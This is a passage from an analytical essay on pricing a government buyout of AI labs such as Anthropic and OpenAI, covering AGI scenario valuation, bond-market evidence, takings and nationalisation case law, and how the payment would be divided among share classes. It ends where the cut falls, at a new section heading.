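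The best reply to Phalippou is that a buyer has to name a price. An investor who finds Anthropic impossible to value can buy something else, but governments that want the company cannot. Even an offer of $1 billion would imply a forecast, and an implausible one for a business that took in $17 billion last quarter. A model at least makes it clear what the parties disagree about. If one side expects a 27.5 per cent margin and the other 15 per cent, they can look for evidence about the likely margin.

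Phalippou is right, though, that these valuations are imprecise. The gap between $1.48 trillion and $1.7 trillion means almost nothing when one valuer's own cases run from $0.45 trillion to $3.4 trillion. Governments would do better to use these models to test a proposed price than to find one.

### An example with three outcomes

Damodaran's trillion dollars of revenue would make Anthropic one of the largest companies in history, but it is a small fraction of the wages employers pay worldwide. AI that could do nearly all the work those wages pay for might earn many times more. The invented figures below show how this possibility affects a price when averaged with very different outcomes. Each value is a present value.

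| Outcome | Chance | Value if it happens | Contribution to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab builds AGI and keeps large profits | 10% | $10 trillion | $1.00 trillion |
| It becomes a solid business | 50% | $0.8 trillion | $0.40 trillion |
| It becomes a weak business | 40% | $0.1 trillion | $0.04 trillion |
| Total | 100% | | $1.44 trillion |

About 70 per cent of the price comes from an outcome that will probably not happen. If a second valuer makes the same assumptions but gives AGI a 5 per cent chance and the solid business 55 per cent, the total falls by $460 billion to $0.98 trillion. The valuers differ by only five percentage points on the probability of AGI, and no experiment or set of accounts could show which of them is right.

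The 10 per cent also combines several guesses. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that AGI arrives soon enough to matter, a 50 per cent chance that this lab is then among the leaders, and a 50 per cent chance that its owners keep the profits. Multiplying these gives 10 per cent. A slightly more pessimistic valuer might guess 30, 40 and 40 per cent, which also seem reasonable but give just under 5 per cent.

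The buyout also poses a political problem, because a price that is fair at the time could look wrong to almost everyone later. In nine cases out of ten, the lab turns out to be worth $0.8 trillion or less, and the governments that paid $1.44 trillion will seem to have wasted a lot of money. In the tenth case, the owners will feel robbed. This is one reason to tie part of the payment to later results.

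We can't tell from share prices how much of this applies to Anthropic. Damodaran and Khan reach the market price, or something close to it, without including a scenario in which AGI arrives. Someone who otherwise expects only a solid business can reach the same total by adding a modest chance of AGI. People who hold these two views may agree on today's price but disagree completely about how much the owners would lose if governments banned private AGI development.

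### Why the AGI case is so hard to price

The $10 trillion figure is even less certain than the probability attached to it. AGI could be enormously useful without making its developer rich, because competition passes most gains on to customers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. If several labs reach AGI within a few months of each other, they may cut prices until they barely cover the cost of computing. If one lab is far ahead and its AI improves itself, its lead and profits might both grow. The argument about the $10 trillion is mostly about which of these is more likely.

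Governments may also prevent the owners from keeping the profits. A company that replaced much of the workforce would be an obvious target for a special tax, price controls or nationalisation. A tax that took half of the AGI profits would reduce the total in the example from $1.44 trillion to $0.94 trillion. This makes the governments' position awkward, because they would be bargaining over profits that the sellers know governments could tax away.

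The labs might also choose to give up some of the profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to 金融界, Damodaran complains that this form lets the company do almost anything with investors' money. The founders, who hold a majority of the votes, could sell AGI cheaply if they believed it should benefit everyone.

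Money might also matter less after AGI. If AGI makes nearly everything cheap, an extra million dollars will matter much less to someone already comfortable. OpenAI used to warn investors that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. But money could matter more to people who live on their wages. If AGI took their jobs and enriched only shareholders, a stake in a lab would pay out when they needed it, so they might reasonably pay more for one today.

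The valuation also depends on the discount rate. A lab worth $26 trillion in ten years is worth about $10 trillion today at 10 per cent, but only $6.4 trillion at 15 per cent. Interest rates would probably rise if AGI looked close, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Faster growth might also raise the lab's profits, which would offset some or all of the fall in value from higher rates. Those higher rates would largely reflect future money being worth less to people who expect to be rich, so a valuer who also marked down future profits for that reason would be counting the same effect twice.

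The worst outcomes hardly affect the price of a lab. By September 2026, the fear that AI could destroy humanity was common enough that *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) discussed it as a risk for the Anthropic and OpenAI listings. But a share cannot be worth less than zero, however much the company harms other people. Shareholders also gain little by holding cash instead, since cash would be worthless too if humanity were destroyed. The price governments would pay for the labs therefore barely reflects the danger that is their main reason to buy them.

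### Do markets expect AGI?

If investors did expect AGI soon, the bond market might be a better place to see it than the price of one company. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), whose title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. They start from a standard economic rule for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

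Real interest rate = impatience + (growth × how fast extra money loses its value to people)

If impatience is 1 per cent, growth is 2 per cent and the last term is 1, the real rate is 3 per cent. With growth of 30 per cent, which some researchers think AGI could bring, the rate would be 31 per cent. If investors instead saw a serious chance of extinction, the rate would also rise, because people who may not be alive in thirty years have little reason to save for then.

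In early 2023 the American government could borrow for thirty years at a real rate of roughly 1.5 per cent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect either kind of AGI within that time. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of inflation expectations from many countries to show that higher expected growth was associated with higher long-term real rates.

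The test is much better at detecting a large chance of AGI than a small one. Suppose a bond pays out in thirty years, and the payment is worth almost nothing to its holder if AGI has arrived by then, because the holder is either very rich or dead. Under the same rule, a 40 per cent chance of AGI should add about 1.7 percentage points to the yearly yield, a 10 per cent chance 0.35 points, and a 5 per cent chance 0.17 points. Changes in inflation risk or government borrowing could easily hide the two smaller increases.

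The evidence from 2023 is also old, given how much AI has improved since. Damodaran wrote in October 2026 that rates were rising, as the theory predicts if investors have begun to take AGI seriously. But the labs and cloud companies are also borrowing huge sums for data centres, which would push rates up even if no lender expected AGI.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and company bonds, and stayed lower for weeks, with the largest movements in long-term bonds. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth, long-term yields should have risen.

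In the model that Andrews and Farboodi use, such a fall means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, whether extinction or great abundance, were less likely. This is evidence against the idea that every impressive new AI model makes investors expect AGI sooner. It does not show that investors thought AGI unlikely, because the study measures changes in their expectations, and a good model can still disappoint people who had hoped for a better one. The number of major releases in the two years was also limited, and other economic news was moving yields at the same time.

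Even a perfect reading of the bond market would leave most of the valuation problem unsolved. Bond prices could help estimate the chance that AGI arrives, but they contain no information about which lab would build it or who would keep the profits. Share prices reflect investors' beliefs about both, mixed with everything else they believe about the company.

*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, argues that uncertainty about growth raises a company's value, so share prices can be very high even when investors expect nothing extraordinary on average. Suppose a business will pay its owners $1 next year and the discount rate is 10 per cent. If the payment grows by 5 per cent a year for ever, the business is worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $20. If growth is equally likely to be 2 or 8 per cent, the business is worth either $12.50 or $50, which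 averages $31.25. Expected growth is still 5 per cent, but the value is 56 per cent higher, because the faster growth would add $30 to the original $20 and the slower growth would subtract only $7.50.

Pástor and Veronesi calculated how uncertain investors would have had to be about future profits to justify technology share prices at their peak in March 2000. The required uncertainty was high but plausible, and it was consistent with the shares' large daily price swings. Anthropic's shares, which rose 64 per cent in just over a week, look similarly volatile. The Nasdaq later lost more than three-quarters of its value. On this view, the fall does not prove that the earlier prices were foolish, because investors learned only afterwards that the less profitable outcome was the true one.

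In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi add a reason why prices may fall even when a technology succeeds. At first, a new technology is a small part of the economy, and investors can spread the risk by owning many other things. As it spreads through the economy, its risk becomes harder to diversify away, so investors demand a higher return for bearing it, which lowers prices. Pástor and Veronesi find price patterns consistent with this in the early American railways and in the internet boom. If AI follows the same pattern, the labs could become cheaper to buy as AGI becomes more likely, although rising profits would push their prices up.

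## What compensation law counts and leaves out

If governments and a lab's owners could not agree on a price, a court would probably have to set one. The court would know no more about AGI than any other valuer, but the law would limit which kinds of value it could count, and those limits could change the price more than any adjustment to a forecast.

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. This usually means fair market value, which the Supreme Court described in *United States v. Miller* (1943) as what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash. For a company with traded shares, the share price is the obvious starting point. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) imagines a company with 100 million shares at $2 each and expects a court to award its owners about $200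 million. He also considers a seizure of only the shares that carry control, which would raise different pricing questions.

### The owner's loss

In *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. City of Boston* (1910), the city laid a street across a small triangle of land. The Chamber owned the land, but a neighbouring company had a right of way over it and a right to light and air. Justice Holmes wrote that the question was "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained". The city therefore had to pay only the owners' loss of $5,000, not the $60,000 the land would have been worth without the neighbour's rights.

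A joint project might gain a great deal from buying a lab, including an end to the race and control over a dangerous technology, but the owners could not charge for those benefits. Because compensation is based on the owners' loss, governments would also have to pay for that loss in full even if they planned to earn less from the lab than its owners would have.

That loss can include things missing from the accounts. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry for more than three years during World War II to wash soldiers' clothes. A jury awarded the owners $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for damage to the plant, but nothing for the customers they had lost. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government also had to pay for any "going-concern value", the extra worth of a working business over its buildings and machines.

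The laundry had recorded the cost of winning customers as a yearly expense, so its books showed no asset. Anthropic accounts for research in much the same way. *Kimball* makes it very hard for a government to offer only the price of a lab's cash and chips, especially as the Court said that even a business losing money could have going-concern value. But the owners must prove this value with "solid evidence", and a government would surely call Phalippou, or someone like him, to testify that nobody can forecast a lab's profits.

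If the government takes only a building and leaves the owner free to move the business elsewhere, it does not normally owe going-concern value. A project that bought a lab's data centres might rely on this rule, but the argument would be weak if a ban on frontier training left the lab with nowhere to move.

*Kimball* is also relevant to the control premium, which at 30 per cent would add $900 billion to the reference case. The Court said that the government pays only for value that one owner could transfer to another. An investor who would refuse $97 a share out of personal faith in Anthropic's mission gets nothing extra for it. If another company would pay more than the market price to control Anthropic, the owners have a better claim, since they could have sold that control. Porcaro expects shareholders to ask for a premium, and the size of any award would probably depend on whether they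 could point to a credible private buyer.

### Value that comes from the government

In *Miller*, the government took land in California to relocate a railway because of a new dam. The area was mostly brush until people learned of the project and a settlement called Boomtown grew up there. The government committed itself to the project in August 1937 and took the land in December 1938. The Supreme Court held that the owners should receive the market value in December 1938, minus any increase since August 1937 due to the likelihood that the government would need their land. Three owners had already received $850 each on account. The final award was lower, so they had to repay the difference.

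If hopes of a generous buyout pushed up Anthropic's shares, governments could use *Miller* to avoid paying for the rise. They would need to show when they committed to the project. A law or a signed treaty would probably count as a commitment, but a minister's speech probably would not.

*United States v. Cors* (1949) concerned an old steam tug whose owner had bought it from the Coast Guard for $2,875 and spent about $5,700 on repairs. The government requisitioned the tug in October 1942 and offered him $9,000. A lower court put its market value at $15,500 and found that the war had added $5,000 of that, partly through busier harbours and partly through the government's own need for ships. The Supreme Court refused to make the government pay a price that "its demand alone has created", and called the excess "hold-up value". The owner could keep any value he had added through his own work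 and money. Because the lower court had not separated the government's demand from the other causes of the increase, the Supreme Court sent the case back for new findings.

*Cors* would matter most if governments bought the labs one at a time. Suppose they bought OpenAI first at a high price, and investors then bid Anthropic up from $1.75 trillion to $2.2 trillion because they expected the same treatment. Under *Cors*, compensation would exclude the extra $450 billion but include any increase from ordinary growth in demand for AI. Separating the two would be at least as hard for a lab as it was for the tug in that case.

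*United States v. Fuller* (1973) is the most dangerous of these cases for the labs. The government took 920 acres from a ranch in Arizona. The ranchers also grazed cattle on 31,461 acres of federal land under revocable permits, which made their own land more valuable. The Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that the government did not have to pay for this added value. It said its earlier cases went far towards establishing a general principle that the government need not pay for value it had created, or that it "might have destroyed" by using other powers.

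Most of a lab's value depends on governments not banning its next model, so a literal reading of this principle would leave its owners with very little, as it would the owners of a brewery or a casino. But the Court said that nobody should push the principle to its "ultimate logical conclusion". The permits in *Fuller* also gave access to government land, whereas a lab trains its models on chips that it owns or rents from other companies. The comparison would be closer if governments required a revocable licence for frontier training and bought the labs a few years later.

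Another decision from the same day helps the owners. *United States v. Fuller*, a commentary in a New York University law journal, points out that the Court held in *Almota Farmers Elevator & Warehouse Co. v. United States* that a tenant should be paid for its buildings according to their useful life, even if its lease would end sooner and it had no legal right to stay longer. By analogy, a lab's owners could claim for profits they reasonably expected, even though no law guaranteed that they could go on training models.

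### One lab at four dates

A joint project makes all these rules harder to apply because it would probably ban anyone else from training frontier models, and the ban would destroy much of the value of the companies to be bought. Most of the price could then depend on the valuation date, the day whose prices and facts are used to set compensation.

An imaginary lab is worth $1 trillion if it can keep training new models and $200 billion if it cannot. The $200 billion is its cash plus what its existing models can still earn. If investors expect no compensation for a training ban, the share price depends on how likely they think a ban is.

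| Date | Chance of a ban, in investors' view | Value of the lab | Who would want this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows of the plan | Close to zero | $1,000 billion | The owners |
| After rumours | 40% | $680 billion | The governments, if they buy early |
| After the announcement | 90% | $280 billion | The governments, if they buy before the ban starts |
| After the ban takes effect | 100% | $200 billion | The governments |

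The $680 billion is 60 per cent of $1,000 billion plus 40 per cent of $200 billion. If the governments could choose the date freely, they would announce the ban, wait for it to take effect and buy the lab at an 80 per cent discount. In the reference case, the same discount would cut the price from $3 trillion to $600 billion.

The governments would first argue that they have the legal power to stop dangerous activities. A state that bans a harmful product does not usually compensate everyone who loses money, and *Kimball* treats such losses as part of the burden of living in a society. Once the ban is in force, a willing buyer would be buying a company that is barred from training frontier models, so on this view its market value is $200 billion.

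The owners would reply that the ban and the purchase are parts of one project. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1970), the Supreme Court restated the *Miller* test and said that a public project should neither raise nor lower the compensation for the property it requires. Justice Powell made a similar point about land in his *Fuller* dissent. If a government takes neighbouring plots for the same project, and its decision to take one lowers the price of another, it may not profit from that fall.

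So the dispute is largely about whether the ban would have happened without the purchase. If one treaty creates the project, bans everyone else from frontier training and provides for the buyout, the owners have a much stronger argument, because frontier training would continue with the governments doing it instead of the labs. If countries had banned all frontier training several years earlier, including their own, the ban would look like an ordinary safety rule and the lower price would be easier to defend.

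A possible compromise comes from the trial judge in *Fuller*, who told the jury that it could count the benefit of the grazing permits but should allow for the chance that the government would withdraw them. The majority rejected this approach, though Powell and three other justices thought it correct. For the imaginary lab, a court might estimate how likely an ordinary safety ban would have been if nobody had proposed a joint project. If the chance were 30 per cent, the lab would be worth $760 billion. The weakness of this method is that someone has to choose the probability.

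The share price would not settle the matter, because it depends partly on what investors expect the court to do. If they were certain that the owners would eventually receive $1 trillion, the shares would trade near that value even after the ban. If they also expected a premium, the shares might rise on the first rumour, and each side would adopt the other's argument. A footnote in *Kimball* makes the general point that property has no real market value after the government takes it, except as a claim for compensation.

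Using the last price before the rumours avoids this circularity but raises another problem. American courts normally value property on the day the government takes it. Suppose the project takes two years to negotiate, and without it the lab would by then have been worth $2 trillion. The owners would ask for $2 trillion, and the governments would prefer the old $1 trillion. If AI companies had instead crashed for unrelated reasons, the governments would prefer the later value. No market price would show what the lab would have been worth, and shares in chip makers or cloud companies would be a poor guide because the ban would hurt them too.

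### British shipyards and a failed bank

European governments have more freedom to choose the valuation date. Britain nationalised 31 aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977 and paid for their shares at average prices from September 1973 to February 1974. That period ended on the day of the election that brought Labour to power with a promise to nationalise them. The owners received no allowance for growth or inflation over the next three years and no control premium, which they said averaged 34 per cent in private takeovers in early 1977.

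In *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the formula. It said compensation must be "reasonably related" to the property's value but can be less than full market value when a government is pursuing economic reform. It also said judges should overrule the legislature's choice only if it was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The court accepted that the prospect of nationalisation could have distorted later prices, and noted that the government had also taken the risk that some companies would lose value. That risk was limited, since the government dropped one shipbuilder from the law after the company became insolvent.

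The British formula also covered companies with no share price. A valuer had to estimate what their shares would have sold for on the stock exchange during the same six months, and this method could work for OpenAI. For a subsidiary that made up a substantial part of its group, the valuer also had to consider the parent's share price. That would help little with Google DeepMind, for the reasons already given.

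Using a three-year-old price would be far harsher for a lab than it was for a shipyard. In September 2025, Anthropic was worth $183 billion, about a tenth of its value at the close of its first day of trading fourteen months later. The European Court of Human Rights might well doubt that compensation so low was reasonably related to the company's value. But the average price over the six months just before governments announced their plans would probably be acceptable, and would still save them a lot of money if the lab was growing quickly.

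Foreign owners may be entitled to more compensation than domestic ones. The court held in *Lithgow* that the general principles of international law on compensation protect only foreigners, partly because foreigners have no vote on the laws that take their property. If France nationalised Mistral, the Dutch company ASML could rely on those principles, unlike Mistral's French founders.

The US government would have less room to copy the British formula. In *Miller*, the Supreme Court said that federal statutes "could not" change the measure of compensation that the Constitution requires. Congress could write a reference period into law, but the courts would still decide whether the resulting compensation was just.

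Britain went much further with Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that ran out of cash in 2007. Its recorded assets were worth more than its debts, but it could no longer borrow, and customers withdrew £4.45 billion within a few days. By the end of the year the Bank of England had lent it about £27 billion. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008, when its shares were worth about £379 million. The law required the valuer to assume that all this support had gone and that the bank was in administration, an insolvency procedure. On those assumptions, the valuer provisionally concluded that the owners should get nothing.

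In *Grainger and Others v. The United Kingdom* (2012), Northern Rock's former owners argued that the government had charged penal interest, expected to get its loans back and hoped to sell the bank at a profit. They said that someone who rescues a perishable asset deserves a reward, but not the asset itself. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their case. According to City A.M.'s *Northern Rock shareholders lose legal fight*, the court reasoned that paying for value that existed only because of state support would encourage other banks "to seek and rely on similar support".

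Some of the owners were unsympathetic. Two hedge funds together held almost a fifth of the shares and had bought all of their holdings after the rescue began, according to the High Court of Justice's judgment in *SRM Global Master Fund Lp v The Commissioners of Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009). But the owners also included about 150,000 small shareholders, many of whom had been customers or employees. An article in the *Chicago Journal of International Law* on property rights and bank nationalizations criticises the European court for deferring completely to the state and for treating these small shareholders the same as the funds.

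An American court reached a similar result in *Starr International v. United States*, which arose from the rescue of the insurer AIG. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government received almost 80 per cent of the company. Starr, a large shareholder, sued for tens of billions of dollars. A trial judge found in 2015 that the government had no legal power to demand the shares, but he awarded nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the claim over the shares, ruling that it belonged to AIG, not its shareholders.

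The Northern Rock valuation and the trial judgment in *Starr* both depended on what the company would have been worth without the government's help. The owners of a healthy lab could ask a court to use the same method to value the lab without the government's ban, which would give them close to the full price. The cases would help a government more if the lab could not pay for its computing contracts and survived on public loans.

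### What investors deserve

Governments could choose to pay more than the law requires. The three main views of a fair price are full market value, the money invested plus a reasonable return, and little or nothing.

The best argument for full market value is that most owners have not had a windfall. Someone who bought Anthropic shares for $97 on the first day paid for the company's prospects, and the profit on the early shares went to whoever sold them. A government that paid this buyer less than market value would be taking savings, often from a pension fund. Having to pay full price also makes governments compare the project with other uses of the money. If they could get the labs for almost nothing, they might buy them even when regulation would work as well.

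The main objection to paying the market price is that it includes the chance of enormous profits from AGI, which many people would say no private investor should have. A buyout at that price would pay shareholders for profits that voters might never have allowed.

Repaying investors what they put in, plus a reasonable return, would remove that windfall without causing the original backers a loss. Regulators have long set electricity and water prices in a similar way. Anthropic raised $141 billion before its listing and about $117.5 billion in it. If the earlier money had been invested for a year on average and earned 10 per cent, the repayment would be about $273 billion. That is less than a sixth of the first-day closing value and about $24 billion more than the company's cash.

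Spread over 18 billion shares, the compensation comes to about $15 each, so the person who paid $97 a share would lose most of their money. The governments could instead repay each owner's purchase price, but then owners of identical shares would receive different amounts, and sales between investors just before the buyout would have raised the total cost.

Paying investors their cost plus a modest return is also unfair to those who back risky companies. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into each of ten start-ups, nine of them fail, and the tenth is worth $20 billion. If the government takes the tenth for its cost plus 10 per cent, the investor gets back $1.1 billion of the original $10 billion. Electricity companies rarely fail, so a modest return on cost is enough to attract investors to them.

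American law gives this approach only limited support. In *Roberts v. New York City* (1935), the Supreme Court accepted an award that valued a railway spur's structure as scrap, some of its rights at no more than their original cost, and its franchise at nothing. But in *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), where the government took over a company's contract to have a ship built, the Court said that compensation depended on the value of the company's rights at that time, not on the instalments it had paid.

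People who want to pay investors little or nothing can point to the risks that the labs impose on everyone else. If AGI might cause a catastrophe, insuring the public against it could cost a lab more than all its expected profits. The share price does not include that cost. A court would not normally deduct anything for a harm that has not happened, but voters may reasonably ask why they should have to pay the owners in order to be safer.

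Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose more narrowly that the government take over the labs if investors give up on them. They think the labs' products are useful but may never make a profit, because models lose their value within months and cheaper rivals are close behind. After the takeover, public laboratories would develop the models, and public utilities would run the computing. Schneier and Sanders oppose "a golden parachute for the executives or investors" and would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service.

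This proposal avoids most of the legal difficulty, because the owners of a failed company have little left to lose. But since it was published in August 2026, Anthropic has completed its listing and its shares have risen well above the offer price, so the condition of failure has not been met. The proposal also suits a government that wants cheap, trustworthy AI services better than one that fears AGI, a goal Schneier and Sanders consider fanciful. A government that fears AGI would want control when a lab was closest to building it, which is probably when the lab's shares would be most expensive.

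A court seems most likely to award the owners of a healthy American lab something near full market value. Repaying costs plus a return may be easiest to defend to voters, but would probably need the owners' consent.

### The effect on future investment

A low price for the labs would also affect companies that nobody plans to buy. If investors in risky businesses think governments will take the successes at cost, they will invest less.

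The lab in the three-outcome example was worth $1.44 trillion, of which $1 trillion came from a 10 per cent chance of AGI profits. If investors expected governments to buy them out for $300 billion when AGI arrived, the lab would be worth only $470 billion today and would find it much harder to raise money for computing.

Some governments might welcome less private investment, since it would help to slow the AI race. The damage would come from investors in other industries who feared the same treatment, perhaps for a company with a vital medicine or a new source of energy. If they saw a 1 per cent chance each year of losing 80 per cent of their investment this way, they would want about 0.8 percentage points more in yearly returns. With Damodaran's discount rate of 9.74 per cent and steady growth of 3.5 per cent, that would lower a company's value by about 11 per cent.

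Whether investors would react this strongly depends on how unusual they thought AGI was. The owners of a drug company might worry very little about a law that applied only to frontier training and had clear technical limits. They would worry more about a vague power to take "strategic" technologies, even if the government never used it.

Full compensation can distort investment too. In *The Taking of Land* (1984), Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed that owners who expect the full value of whatever they build may build too much on land that the government is likely to need. A lab that was sure of a full buyout would have little reason to avoid building data centres that a ban would leave idle. Governments could reduce this problem by not compensating labs for projects begun after a set date.

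The greater practical danger may be that a credible rumour of a low price could cut off new funding for the labs before the purchase. Anthropic has promised far more spending on computing than its cash can cover, and OpenAI is still raising money. A lab that then needed public loans would start to look like Northern Rock, and its owners would say that the government had caused the crisis and was using it to lower the price.

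Governments could limit this by announcing the valuation date and method on the same day as the plan. In July 1974, Britain announced that it would nationalise the shipyards, but it did not explain how it would pay for them until March 1975.

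## How the price is divided among share classes

Once governments have a total price for a lab, they must divide it among owners whose rights may differ. Some shares entitle their owners to be paid before anyone else. Others carry votes but no claim on the money, so a government might be able to take control by buying only those shares.

### Liquidation preferences

Investors in private companies often ask for a liquidation preference, the right to a fixed sum before ordinary shareholders receive anything. For example, an investor who puts in 100 for 20 per cent of a company can take either the 100 or 20 per cent of the price when someone buys the company.

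| Price of the company | 20 per cent of the price | Investor takes | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 300 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
| 80 | 16 | 80 | 0 |

The preference changes the result only when the price is below 500, the valuation at which the investor bought, so it matters mainly if a lab is bought after a crash. Some investors also negotiate the right to share in the remainder after taking their money back. At a price of 300, that right would give this investor 140.

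Preferences should not affect a purchase of Anthropic, because all its shares with a claim on money now have the same claim. This is less certain for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every owner held the same type of stock after its restructuring in October 2025, but the company has since raised about $137 billion. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced the first $110 billion, does not mention a preference.

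If the new investors have a simple right to their money back, that right would not change how the price is divided at the reference valuation of $1.25 trillion. At $600 billion, they would take $137 billion instead of about $92 billion, and the other owners would lose the difference. If governments first banned frontier training and then paid only $250 billion, the new investors would receive more than half the money for about 15 per cent of the shares. A low price could therefore hurt employees and the OpenAI Foundation much more than it would hurt the new investors.

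### Why headline valuations can be too high

Preferences can also make a company look more valuable than it is. The usual valuation multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, although older shares may have weaker rights. In the example above, the investor paid 100 for 20 per cent, which gives a headline value of 500.

Suppose that a buyer will eventually pay either 700 or 60, with equal probability. The investor will receive either 140 or 60, an average of 100, which is what it paid. The average price of the whole company is 380. The ordinary shares will receive either 560 or nothing, so they are worth 280, compared with 400 at the headline value.

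Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured this effect in 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They used the terms in legal filings to value each class of share separately. Reported valuations averaged 48 per cent above estimated fair value, and were more than double it for 14 companies. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56 per cent. At estimated fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

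The protections behind these gaps varied. Gornall and Strebulaev found that 30 per cent of the companies had put recent investors ahead of all others, 24 per cent had let them veto a listing at a lower price, and 15 per cent had guaranteed them a return if the company listed. The payments company Square raised money at a valuation of about $6 billion in 2014. It went public a year later at a pre-listing value of $2.66 billion (Stanford GSB, 2017).

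The study covers much smaller companies from an earlier period, so its average overstatement is a poor guide to OpenAI. Applying it would reduce $1.25 trillion to about $845 billion. If OpenAI's newest shares have the same terms as the others, no correction is needed. Governments would need to see the terms of the November round before they knew whether to ask for a discount.

### OpenAI's old limit on profits

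Until the restructuring, OpenAI's investors held capped-profit interests, which limited their total return to a set multiple of the sum invested. OpenAI (2019) introduced the system with a limit of 100 times for the first round of investors. Any further returns would belong to the non-profit that controlled the company. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, however valuable OpenAI became.

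OpenAI negotiated each investor's limit separately and expected later limits to be lower than the 100-fold limit for the first round. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now". Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so the 100-fold limit did not automatically apply to it.

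A cap on returns limits what private investors can receive in a buyout. Suppose investors have put $20 billion into a lab and can receive at most ten times that amount. At a price of $1 trillion, they get $200 billion and the non-profit gets $800 billion. At $3 trillion, the investors still get $200 billion, and the non-profit gets the rest. The whole purchase is cheap only if the non-profit gives up its share, perhaps because it thinks a joint project would serve its mission.

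The cap would also make much of the argument about AGI irrelevant to the value of the investors' claims. Suppose the investors in the earlier example with three outcomes are paid first, up to a limit of $200 billion in present value. They would receive $200 billion in the two better outcomes and $100 billion in the worst, or $160 billion on average. Moving five percentage points of probability from AGI to the solid business lowered the lab's value by $460 billion, but it would not change the value of these capped claims.

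OpenAI's 2019 terms would also have suited a joint project because the company said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors". Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their financial interests. A government could have argued that they had accepted the risk of a merger that paid them little or nothing, though the investors would surely have disputed whether a government project shared OpenAI's values.

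The Economist reported in 2023 that these limits would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times would become about 620 times after ten years. The restructuring later removed the limits.

### Who owns OpenAI now

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that Microsoft, venture investors, employees and the Foundation now all hold these shares. The Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps in return for 26 per cent of the company and a warrant, a right to more shares if the price rises far enough. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held 47 per cent.

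The exchange protected the Foundation if OpenAI became only moderately successful, but the Foundation gave up much of what it might have received if OpenAI built AGI. In the imaginary lab with $20 billion of capped investment, the non-profit would receive nothing at a price of $200 billion, while a 26 per cent stake would be worth $52 billion. At $10 trillion, it would receive $9.8 trillion under the caps and $2.6 trillion from the stake. Private owners now share fully in any increase in the price a government would pay for the lab.

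OpenAI has not published an updated list of ownership percentages, but its announcements allow an estimate. In February 2026 it valued the Foundation's stake at "over $180 billion", based on a company valuation of $730 billion before the new money. The round eventually raised $122 billion, which brought the company's valuation to $852 billion. A $180 billion stake is about 21 per cent of that. The November money reduced the Foundation's share only slightly.

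| Owner | Estimated stake | Value in the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 22% | $270 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation, without its warrant | About 21% | $260 billion |
| SoftBank | About 13% | $160 billion |
| Amazon | About 6% | $70 billion |
| Nvidia | About 3.5% | $45 billion |
| Other investors and employees | About 35% | $445 billion |

The SoftBank figure comes from its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), which gives an expected stake of about 13 per cent after total investments of $64.6 billion. The estimates for Amazon and Nvidia assume that Amazon pays the full $50 billion and Nvidia the full $30 billion they promised in February. The Microsoft estimate assumes that its stake shrank by the same proportion as the Foundation's. New shares for employees would lower most of these percentages a little.

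An ownership table that appeared online in April gives higher figures for the two largest owners. Parameter reports a 25.8 per cent stake for the Foundation and a $228 billion stake for Microsoft, almost 27 per cent of $852 billion. These figures are close to the stakes before the round, and the table appears to draw on public information. At 25.8 per cent, the Foundation's shares would have been worth $220 billion, well above the amount OpenAI announced.

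The warrant is harder to price. It gives the Foundation "significant additional equity" if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The price has roughly doubled since the restructuring, so it would have to rise about fivefold from here by 2040. The Foundation's rights are probably worth more now than the $26.8 billion recorded in its 2025 accounts. In a buyout, the Foundation could ask for the present value of the equity it might receive. Governments might answer that their ban on private training had reduced the chance of receiving it to almost zero, which would repeat the dispute over the valuation date.

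### Anthropic's five classes

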